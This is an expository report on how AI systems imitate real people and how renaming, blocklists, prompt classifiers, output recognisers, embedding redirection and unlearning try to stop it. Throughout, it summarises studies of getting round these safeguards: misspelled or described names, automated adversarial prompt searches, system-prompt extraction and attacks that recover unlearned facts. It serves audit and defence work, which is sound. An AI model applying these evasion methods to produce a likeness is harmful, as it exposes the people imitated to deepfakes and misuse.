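*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel et al., 2023) tested whether people could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of GPT-3 fine-tuned on his works. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions, and participants tried to pick his answer from a set of five. Experts on his work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so the experiment mainly shows how early a model could confuse specialists.

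Results depend heavily on who judges. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built simulations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers then ranked the volunteer's real replies against simulated ones. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any simulation's, but the strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the simulations. The study used one volunteer and a small model, so it is weak evidence of how good imitations can get. But it suggests that strangers are poor judges when the target is a private person.

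In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had people chat with a friend and an impersonator at the same time and guess which was the friend. Participants guessed right in 17 of 30 rounds when the impersonator was another friend, and in 13 of 20 when it was an AI system imitating one of the researchers. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The second is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the system might have been impossible to tell from the researcher or fairly easy to spot.

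The interviews afterwards are more useful to an auditor. Most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. Judges often identified the AI system because it overdid the imitation. They complained of too many emojis, and one noticed that it used "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. These judges could tell whom the system was imitating but rejected it as a poor copy. The experiments with Dennett, the volunteer and the researcher all measured whether people could tell an imitation from the original, which is a much stricter test than whether they could recognise who was being imitated. To test recognisability, an auditor could show people an output without a name or an original to compare it with, and ask whom it reminds them of.

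Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. The model receives a description of the person and an output, and returns a score or picks the likeliest speaker. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *TwinVoice* (2025), a judging model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, but the comparison covered only 50 items. In *PersonaArena* (2026), agreement with human ratings depended on the judge, with correlations of 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.67 for Qwen3-32B and 0.68 for several judges combined.

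Scoring an assigned role is a different task from identifying who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested speaker identification with dialogue from novels, screenplays and videos. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, and people 90.8%. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers had removed every item on which another model was confident of the right answer. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones would very likely do better. Still, it seems sensible to use a judging model to sort outputs and to have people who know the target check a sample, including some that the model passed.

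### Scores and legal tests

The Bombay High Court's test is whether the public can identify Arijit Singh, which depends on how famous he is, who is listening and what else is on the screen. The name of the "Nanami" account, for instance, would have made anime fans more likely to think of Tsuda. A network given only the audio cannot take this context into account. Comparing a copy with the original side by side suits New York's layperson test, but for an Indian order it would make more sense to ask members of the public whom they recognise.

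People can recognise who a parody imitates even when its measured similarity to that person is low. For example, a comic impression that exaggerates a singer's vibrato may score low against her recordings, even though listeners know who it is. A similarity score also cannot show whether the parody is legal.

Lookalikes cause the opposite problem, because a different person can also score high. NIST (2022) published a separate report on face recognition and twins. For voices, *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) treats resemblance and identity as separate things to measure. It checks networks against listeners' similarity ratings using only pairs of different speakers. This is because, with pairs from the same speaker, a network could seem good at judging resemblance when it was only recognising the person.

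A common style can match many people at once. If a model writes brisk, ordinary newspaper prose, a verifier may match it to the columnist and to dozens of her colleagues, so the match is weak evidence that the model is imitating her. Scoring the same output against other people of the same kind shows whether the match is specific to one person. To test the defence that the "Nanami" narrator was generic, an auditor could compare the narrator's voice with Tsuda's and with those of fifty other Japanese baritones. If Tsuda's voice was far closer than the rest, and listeners named him without prompting, the defence would look weak, although the uploader might still have made the voice from a friend's recordings.

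## Renaming the imitation

Renaming removes the target person's name and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, but the name can be in several places. The product may display it, a hidden persona instruction may contain it, and the service may accept it as user input. If a company relabels a chatbot "Film star" but keeps the hidden instruction to speak as Sonakshi Sinha, users will get much the same chatbot.

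Renaming may be a complete remedy if the imitation consisted of little more than the person's name, but it removes only the name if people would still recognise the person's face, voice or style.

### When the name is most of the imitation

Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by Superhuman, launched a feature named Expert Review in August 2025, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* describes how paying users pasted in their work and received AI-generated comments "inspired" by well-known people. The supposed experts ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics, and apparently none had given permission.

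Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name. On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action in a New York federal court (Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026)). She is the only named plaintiff and puts damages for the class at more than $5 million, according to a Wired report quoted in FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026). Her complaint alleges that Superhuman used hundreds of experts' names and drew on their published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give" (*Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*).

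At about the same time, Superhuman disabled the feature and announced that experts would be able to opt out in future, according to Library Learning Space. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* reports that the company admitted it "fell short". The opt-out suggests that the company meant to bring the feature back in some form. An opt-out would amount to renaming the imitation one person at a time, and would protect only experts who had heard of it. The withdrawal did not end Angwin's suit, which was still pending in late March 2026.

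If Superhuman had kept the feature and deleted only the names, readers would probably have recognised very little of Angwin in what was left. A short comment on a stranger's paragraph leaves little room for a personal style, and the public knows her articles, not how she edits. She said the edits under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex" (LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026)), and without her name they would have been ordinary bad automated advice.

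Bad edits might still be recognisable as a particular expert's, just as a poor impression can be. An auditor could easily test this by taking comments generated for twenty experts, deleting the names, and asking people who know the experts' work to match each comment to its expert. If these judges are right about one time in twenty, they are doing no better than chance, and only the names linked the comments to the experts. If they are right half the time, renaming would leave a recognisable imitation.

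After a renaming, the hidden instruction might still mention Angwin, though the company could fix this by editing a line of text. Her articles might also still be in the training data or in material the software looks up, where users wouldn't see them either. Renaming wouldn't remove the articles, so it would not answer her complaint about the use of her published work.

### Why a description can replace a name

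The captions an image model learns from mention a famous person's profession, best-known roles and clothes as well as their name, and training links all these words to the same face. One attribute usually fits too many people to identify anyone, but several together may fit only one. Suppose a model knows 100,000 public figures, and three unrelated attributes each fit one in fifty of them. By chance, about 100,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 50 ÷ 50 = 0.8 people would have all three, so a prompt with those attributes fits the target and perhaps one other person. If the target appears in far more pictures, the model will usually draw the target. Real attributes overlap, so identifying one person may take more than three.

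*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 fictional characters from film, television and video games. The researchers gave prompts to several generators, mainly Playground v2.5, and used the model GPT-4V to check whether each picture contained a copyrighted character. The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario consistently. The table gives their results for Playground, rounded to whole characters.

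| Prompt | Characters recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The name | 30 |
| 50 keywords, without the name | 30 |
| 20 keywords | 28 |
| A description of about 60 words | 21 |
| The 5 keywords that most often accompany the name in a large set of captions | 20 |
| 10 keywords | 14 |
| The name, rewritten as a description of a similar character | 14 |
| The name with one letter changed | 8 |
| The name with three letters changed | 1 |

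With enough keywords, the name made no difference. Five common caption words did better than a list of ten, so the choice of words mattered as well as the number.

The rewriting result comes closest to measuring renaming directly. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 had a language model rewrite users' prompts before it drew the image, and He and colleagues imitated this step using instructions that other people had extracted from the system. The rewrite turned "Mario" into a middle-aged man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Almost half of the characters that had appeared when prompts used their names still appeared after rewriting removed the names. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the common caption words than those that didn't, so dropping the attributes along with the name seems to help.

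For artists, the extracted instructions did nearly the opposite. They told the language model to replace an artist's name with three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. This removes the name but is meant to keep the style, which can be enough to identify the artist. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) covers 110 artists and finds that software trained on examples of their styles is good at identifying the artist named in a prompt from the picture alone.

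### Real people

Real people may be harder to evoke by description than Mario, because words can describe his costume almost completely, while a description of an actor's face could fit thousands of people. But a prompt can also identify someone by a role, a relative or a famous event. *SHIFT* (2026) includes a small test of such indirect references using the cartoon dog Snoopy. The pictures scored between 22 and 25 for similarity to the word "Snoopy", compared with 28 when the prompt used his name and between 14 and 17 after the researchers suppressed him.

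The evidence on real people is thinner. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tests of whether the system refused or altered requests for public figures. In more than 100,000 requests to an early version, OpenAI found that the system occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had named. After OpenAI added safeguards, requests by name produced no public figures in a test with 500 prompts, while random or implicit generation, for instance from a request for "a famous pop star", fell to 0.7%, according to The Decoder. That rate is low, but it came from early users' trials, not a determined attempt to get one particular person. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes an odder case, in which an old version of Stable Diffusion reproduced an identifiable person from a prompt that apparently contained only wording associated with a product.

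A newer test, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), deliberately includes celebrities. It covered 14 image generators in March 2026, using 201 subjects, including Taylor Swift and the Korean actor Park Bo-gum. Each subject had nine prompts, six of which used keywords or descriptions instead of the name. All 14 generators readily produced recognisable material. This result pools celebrities with characters and logos, and named prompts with unnamed ones, so it doesn't show how often a description alone produces an actor's likeness. A small language model wrote the descriptions, and a persistent user could probably write better ones.

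### When the model no longer knows the name

A model can stop recognizing a name while keeping much of what it learned under that name. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, it replaced the component that processes prompts, and many artists' names stopped having much effect, including that of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name had been among the most popular in prompts. Some users stayed with the older version, and others trained small add-on files to restore his style. Those add-ons were trained on examples of his work, so they don't prove that the style was still in the model, but they show that he gained little protection when his name stopped working in prompts.

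Developers can also delete names from captions before training. Some users suspect that this happened with the Flux family of image models, which are poor at drawing celebrities, as Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, mention. Their own work offers a way to check whether a model recognises a name, without photographs of the person or access to the weights. The auditor asks for several pictures under one name and measures how much the faces differ. If the model knows the person, it should draw roughly the same face each time, and if not, it invents a new one. With face embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and their average $\bar{e}$, the spread is

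$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|e_i-\bar{e}\|^2$$

Two identical faces give a spread of 0. Two toy embeddings at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5) and give a spread of 0.5. A second measure compares the average face with the one the model draws for some other name. A close resemblance would suggest a generic face.

Alper and colleagues tried this on 1,269 public figures, pairing each real name with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. On the best of four models, they used both measures to separate real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 overall and 0.95 among the more famous half. The other three models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 overall. The test suits an order about a name, but passing it shows only that the name no longer produces the face. If the developer deleted the names but kept the photographs, a description might still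 produce it.

### Musicians' names and sounds

A Massachusetts lawsuit raises the same question about music. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, the music generator that GEMA took to court in Munich. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Suno trained its model on recordings paired with the performers' names and descriptions of their traits. They say the model learned from this to connect each name with a musician's timbre, phrasing and expressive character, and that these "identifying attributes" are now in its weights. Suno has said publicly that it intentionally does not use artists' names as a category of training metadata, and that its filters block them in prompts. It had not yet answered the complaint when FindLaw covered the case, and no court has tested the allegations.

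According to the complaint, Suno used to reject a blocked name outright but now replaces it with styles. Taylor Swift's name becomes "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". The plaintiffs say that when Suno replaced the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, the song still imitated his bright, slightly nasal voice. They also allege that people publish guides to getting a particular act's sound without naming the act, and that subscribers can save the vocals from one generated song and use them in another. If subscribers can reuse vocals, they need to get a name past the filter only once, because the saved voice works without it.

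The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these examples, and the complaint describes no blind listening test. Some examples show little more than a genre. When they typed the name of Guy Forsyth, a blues musician and one of the plaintiffs, Suno described its song as "Blues-rock with a swampy mid-tempo shuffle", which would suit many musicians. Swift's four replacement tags probably don't identify her either. It would be more informative to play people songs made from a name, from its replacement tags and for other artists, and ask whom they hear. If listeners hear only salsa and not Lavoe, Suno has kept a genre, and the plaintiffs disclaim ownership of any genre.

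Renaming would not satisfy these plaintiffs even if it worked perfectly. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* reports that they want the court to forbid Suno to collect, keep or profit from musicians' names, voices and other distinctive traits without the musicians' consent. They cite *White v. Samsung*, a 1992 case about an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and dress beside a game-show board. A federal appeals court accepted that the advertisement could exploit the identity of the show's presenter, Vanna White, although it did not name her and nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. The plaintiffs' main evidence is still the use of names, and most of the proposed classes consist of musicians whose names Suno accepts or has accepted as prompts.

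### What a test of renaming must include

An auditor should begin with other forms of the name, including misspellings, unusual spacing, nicknames, stage names and birth names. The evidence on altered spellings conflicts. Changing one letter stopped Playground from producing most characters, while the *Class Action Complaint* alleges that trivial changes got famous singers' names past Suno's filter and still produced songs that evoked the singers. Some newer systems may be better at matching a misspelling to the intended name, so a result from one system doesn't carry over to another. The complaint also alleges that using the rapper Common's birth name produced songs in his style.

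Other languages and scripts need separate tests. A blocklist that contains "Asha Bhosle" may not contain her name in Hindi or Marathi, and Kenjiro Tsuda's fans mostly write his in Japanese. The result can also depend on when the system checks the request. In 2023 ChatGPT translated requests into English before passing them to DALL·E 3, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*. A blocklist of English names would be more likely to catch a foreign spelling after that translation.

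Descriptions should cover the person's appearance or sound, as well as roles, relationships and events that point to them. The auditor should also try whatever wording the company substitutes for the name. Each kind needs more than one description. He et al. wrote 100 for every character and ranked them by how close they were to the name in the model's representation of text. The closest descriptions produced about 24 of the 50 characters, and the most distant produced 16. Researchers use descriptions in the same way to test models that have supposedly unlearned someone.

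Whoever judges the outputs should not know which person the auditor was trying to get the model to imitate. In a test by He et al., GPT-4V's answers matched the human majority on 82.5% of pictures when the prompt asked whether any copyrighted character appeared, but on only 69% when the prompt named the character to look for.

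## Filtering prompts and outputs

Unlike renaming, a filter can stop the imitation from reaching the user, at least on the company's own servers. Some filters look for names, some evaluate the whole prompt, and some compare the finished picture, recording or text with the target person's likeness, voice or writing. A newer type changes the numbers that represent the prompt while the model is generating a picture.

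### Blocking a name

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which stops any request or answer that contains a listed name. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It gave an error message and ended the chat. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), people soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

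The check evidently covered ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also caused the error, although that request does not contain the name. Questions whose answer was Zittrain's name failed too, according to an article of his quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs. But the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which developers use to send prompts to its models. OpenAI had put the filter in the ChatGPT product, and the model could still write every name on the list.

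Ars Technica traces the filter to Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT produced a false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually exposed other people's misconduct. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had also complained of invented accusations. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, Scorza, an Italian lawyer, had apparently asked OpenAI to delete his data under European law. Zittrain said he had made no such request.

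Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the filter was for. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes one candidate, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, and in his last years the professor had payments frozen and travel disrupted. OpenAI would not say whether the filter was connected to him. It said only that a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and it had removed the block by 3 December.

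While it lasted, the block affected everyone called David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image with the name in barely legible type could stop a session.

OpenAI used its blocklist to prevent false statements about people, and Turley complained that ChatGPT had "effectively erased" people like him after they pointed out its errors. A blocklist is even less suited to preventing imitation. It would block a short biography of Hood, which doesn't imitate him, but allow a speech in his style that never names him. It also can't catch prompts that describe a subject without naming it, such as the one that produced Mario.

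### Classifying the prompt

A prompt classifier is a model that estimates whether a request as a whole is acceptable. It can in principle catch a description of an actor that doesn't name her. But it runs before the picture exists, so it can't catch a likeness that the generator produces from an innocent request. If it reads only text, it also misses a face in an uploaded photograph.

The most systematic test of such checks on named people used politicians. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into requests for photographs, then wrote a slightly reworded version of each. They sent all 400 prompts to three image services every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. OpenAI's service blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI's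 blocked 15%, and StarryAI's blocked none.

The services blocked prompts inconsistently. Only three prompts failed every week on any service. When OpenAI's service blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other version only 25% of the time, even though both named the same politician. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its block rate jumped to about 64% with no clear change of policy. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the election. An auditor testing the service in September would have reached a very different conclusion from one testing it on election day.

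An accepted prompt did not necessarily produce a likeness, because OpenAI's system rewrote the prompts it accepted and removed the politician's name from 99% of them. It replaced "Tim Walz" with "a Caucasian male politician", for example, which is another use of renaming, applied here to the prompt.

Companies tend to publish how many requests they reject. Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of more than 250,000 rejected requests for pictures of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election. That is good evidence of demand, but a court would also need an estimate of how many requests succeeded.

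### Checking the finished output

A recogniser checks the model's output. It blocks a picture if the similarity between a face in it and the target person's face exceeds the match threshold. The check is the same whether the user typed a name, a misspelling or a description, or uploaded a photograph. It can still miss a caricature, or a figure seen from behind in a famous costume, and it can't account for a name that the user adds later. A recogniser for prose can miss new sentences in a columnist's style.

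Even a very accurate recogniser lets some imitations through if enough people try. Suppose users make a million attempts to get pictures of Samantha Ruth Prabhu, and the recogniser misses 1 in 10,000. Then 100 pictures reach users. The company can lower the threshold to catch more of them, but it will then block more pictures of other people. The table uses invented error rates and assumes that users also make 100 million pictures of other people.

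| Match threshold | Share of attempts missed | Pictures of Prabhu delivered | False match rate | Other people's pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |

At 0.60 the bargain looks good, since the filter stops 999,900 pictures of Prabhu and wrongly blocks 1,000 others. It gets much worse if the service has to protect many people. With 10,000 people on the list, the software compares every picture with 10,000 faces. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent picture matches at least one of them is

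$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

The service would then wrongly block about 9.5 million of the 100 million pictures. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would cut that to about one million, but ten times as many imitations of each protected person would get through. A filter that works well for one court order may therefore work badly for thousands.

The errors also aren't spread evenly. The service might block nearly every picture of a woman who looks very like Prabhu. It might also stop Prabhu herself from brightening a holiday photograph, because a face match can't establish consent. A user who finds a request that gets through can repeat it and tell others, so the 100 misses might all come from one trick. Even one obscene picture can do serious harm once someone posts it.

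Combining filters catches more attempts than using one alone. If a prompt classifier and a face check each miss 1 attempt in 100 and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 10,000. In practice the errors probably overlap, for instance when a vague request produces a partly hidden face.

### Redirecting the prompt during generation

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it in steps, typically a few dozen. Each step is guided by an embedding of the prompt, which contains one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that can change this embedding during generation. At each step, a classifier examines the embedding, the partly finished picture and the step number. If it detects unwanted content, a second component shifts the vectors of the tokens responsible so that the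 generator draws something else.

For a token with vector $p$, the shifted vector is roughly

$$\hat{p}=p+s\,\alpha\,m\,\|p\|\,d$$

Here $d$ is a direction of length 1 that leads away from the unwanted content, $\|p\|$ is the length of the original vector, and $m$ is close to 1 for words that carry that content and close to 0 for the rest. The add-on also sets $\alpha$, the strength of the shift, between 0 and 1. The operator sets $s$, an overall multiplier. In a toy example, a token has the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. If $d$ = (0, −1), $m$ = 1, $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $s$ = 2, the shift is 2 × 0.4 × 1 × 5 = 4 units in the direction $d$, and the new vector is (3, 0). In a request for a lake in the style of Van Gogh, the add-on should shift the vectors for "Van Gogh" and leave the vector for "lake" unchanged.

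The add-on learned these shifts from 600 pairs of prompts that differed only in the unwanted content, such as "a naked woman on a beach" and the same woman well clothed. The method is a form of suppression because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, though Liu and colleagues call it unlearning. They tested it on nudity, Van Gogh's style and pictures of churches. The table gives the share of attempts that still produced the content.

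| Type of attempt | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Less explicit or paraphrased requests | 0.7% | – | – |
| Existing prompts designed to evade filters | 1.7% | – | – |
| Automated search for a prompt that works | 9.4% | 50.2% | 3.1% |
| The same search, adapted to evade the detector | 1.6–7.8% | – | – |

A classifier that examines the half-finished picture as well as the text misses fewer prompts designed to evade filters than one that reads only the text. The text-only classifier was right at 52% of steps on these prompts, compared with 89% on more ordinary ones. Since a single detection at any step triggers the shift, it is fairer to compare how often each classifier failed at every step. The text-only version did so for 6.5% of the evasive prompts, and the full version for 0.4%.

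The adapted search succeeded less often than the original, even though an attacker who takes the detector into account should do at least as well as one who ignores it. This suggests that a better adaptive attack exists, so the true success rate could be well above 7.8%.

None of the three tests involved a real person's face. The closest was the test on Van Gogh's style, which is recognisably one person's, and the automated search succeeded half the time. Liu and colleagues also added SafeRedir to eight models that other researchers had already altered to remove the style, and the search still succeeded at least 40% of the time on each. A face might be easier to suppress than a style because, like a church, it occupies a definite part of the picture, or harder because the add-on would have to distinguish one woman from many who resemble her. The method would probably do little about a face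 that a user supplies as a photograph, since it corrects only the vectors that come from the text. All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, or closely related models.

### What tests of current services found

Hoag and colleagues' test of 14 image generators pooled celebrities with characters and logos, but journalists have looked specifically at real people in Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. In June 2026, months after xAI had pledged to act, the service was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026). *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the journalists found dozens of new violations in only a couple of days. A picture still online may predate the current filter, so it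 doesn't prove that the generator would make it again. But hosting it would violate a takedown order like Prabhu's.

Some documented safeguards for video are labels. When the Business & Human Rights Centre asked OpenAI in December 2025 about its video generator Sora, the company cited moving watermarks, metadata that records a downloaded file's origin, and internal systems. Watermarks and metadata may help viewers realise that a video is fake, but Sora has still produced the imitation. The allegation OpenAI was answering included a complaint that Sora's watermark was very easy to hide.

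The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested fake election material between February and October 2026. The tests exposed weaknesses that a likeness filter could share, although they were not about likeness. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that would make a fake government memo only with a watermark saying it was fictional. The faster version of ChatGPT removed the watermark on request. In another test, the image service Runway replaced mail ballots with ordinary letters, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back. If a service replaces an actor's face with a stranger's, a second service might undo the change just as easily.

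Results also changed within months. By October OpenAI had closed the gap between its two versions, while Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. Ahmed and Doyle repeated the spring tests on six image generators in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) and found real improvement at only one company.

### Speed and control

Despite these faults, a filter is often the only remedy that a company can apply in time. A deadline can be as short as the 36 hours in Sonakshi Sinha's case, and OpenAI has said that it needs six months to train a model. Filters also use little memory and computing time. SafeRedir takes up 50 megabytes and adds less than 1.5% to the time needed to generate a picture. A company can quickly correct a mistake in a filter, as OpenAI did with "David Mayer", and can often reuse the filter when it changes models. Liu and colleagues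 trained SafeRedir on one model, and it suppressed the targeted content in at least 94% of pictures when applied to six related models.

The same convenience makes a filter a weak guarantee. An employee can quickly switch it off or raise its threshold, and customers may not notice. The company may also leave it off one way of accessing the model, as OpenAI did with its API. Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion can run it without SafeRedir. Even where an order permits suppression, the company can show that the filter stays on in a service it hosts, but not in copies of the model that others run.

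### What the French regulator accepts

Data protection law sometimes lets a company filter a model's outputs instead of changing the model. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, calls retraining the most effective way to erase someone's data from a model. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts output filters if the company demonstrates that they are effective and robust, meaning that "they cannot be circumvented". Taken literally, that requirement would rule out every filter described here, including SafeRedir. CNIL presumably means something less strict, but it doesn't say what error rate it would accept.

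CNIL decides what is proportionate by weighing the sensitivity of the data and the possible harm against the cost to the company. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that correctly informs users about public figures' roles. The company may in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. Famous actors, whom people are especially likely to imitate, could therefore have a weaker claim to removal than private individuals. However, obscene fakes do far more harm than accurate facts about someone's career, which should count in the actor's favour.

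CNIL allows a company to filter outputs until the next scheduled retraining. The company normally has one month to answer a request, or three if the case is complex.

CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have objected, partly because a filter built on a list can reveal who is on it. This happened with ChatGPT when social media users found several of the blocked names by typing them in. A general rule for imitation might be to refuse realistic pictures of any identifiable person. That would protect people who have never heard of the service, but it would also block pictures of actors who have consented to them.

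CNIL's guidance concerns personal data, so it doesn't settle what a company must do under a publicity-rights order from Tokyo or Mumbai. CNIL also doesn't treat filtering as deletion, because the data remains in the model. It warns that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

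## Unlearning the person

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights, so the model should stop producing the target person even when someone runs it without any filter.

The developer usually needs a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, such as captioned photographs of Samantha Ruth Prabhu, and a retain set, which contains examples of what should stay the same, such as photographs of other actors. Results on the forget set mean little without results on the retain set, because a model so damaged that it produces only grey noise would also pass a test of whether it had stopped drawing Prabhu.

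### How a language model unlearns

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training texts more probable, and gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction for texts in the forget set. After enough steps, the model gives those texts a tiny probability and writes something else.

This procedure lowers the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer *y* after a prompt *x*. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm can keep falling forever. When the probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, for example, the logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2. Users would hardly notice the difference, but every further step changes weights that the model also needs for writing about everyone else.

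Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation, or NPO, in 2024 to slow this damage. It compares the model during unlearning, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training tries to reduce this loss, averaged over the forget set:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

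The developer chooses β, a positive number. The fraction starts at 1, because the two models are identical at first, and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets. The loss then approaches (2/β) × log 1, which is 0. NPO's loss can never go below 0, because the number inside the logarithm is never less than 1. With gradient ascent, damaging the model further can always improve the score. The table shows the effect for β = 1.

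| Probability of the answer, compared with the original model | Logarithm of that ratio (gradient ascent) | NPO loss | Force of NPO's push, compared with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 times lower | −6.9 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Once an answer is 100 times less likely than it was before unlearning, NPO's updates against it are about a fiftieth as strong as gradient ascent's would be. With a smaller β, the updates weaken later. The bound limits how strongly training suppresses each answer, but it doesn't control what else changes in the model, so NPO can still ruin it.

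A different approach edits the model's internal representations. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers for the next layer to work on. In a method called RMU, the developer picks one layer and trains the model on two goals at once:

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the layer's output, $x_f$ is a text from the forget set and $x_r$ is one from the retain set. The first term pulls the output for the forget text towards $c\,u$, a large vector in a fixed random direction, which later layers can't use. The second keeps the output for the retain text close to the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two. RMU was designed mainly to remove hazardous knowledge. One person may be harder to separate from the rest, because an article about Asha Bhosle is much like an article about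 any other singer, whereas a text about making a pathogen is quite different from most other texts.

### Forgetting facts about someone

Much of the research on unlearning people from language models tests whether the model can still produce facts about them. In 2024 Jin and colleagues published RWKU, a benchmark with 200 famous people. Whoever does the unlearning receives only the model and a name, and has to produce a suitable forget set. The test includes 6,984 adversarial probes, such as questions that are in another language, set inside a role-play, or accompanied by a hint. After unlearning, models were more likely to produce the facts in response to these probes or fill-in-the-blank prompts than in response to plain questions.

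Those probes were fixed in advance, whereas the Dynamic Unlearning Attack (Yuan et al., AAAI 2025) used a program to search for extra text that would make a model answer. It recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge on 55.2% of the questions, even without access to the unlearned model's weights. Although the models in both studies are now old, the results show why an auditor shouldn't accept a developer's test that uses only one wording of each question.

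More recently, *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, could forget which name belongs to a face. The aim was for the model to forget three men, the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne, but still recognise seven others, including the actor Benedict Cumberbatch. The experiment used 500 photographs of each man and kept a fifth of them for testing.

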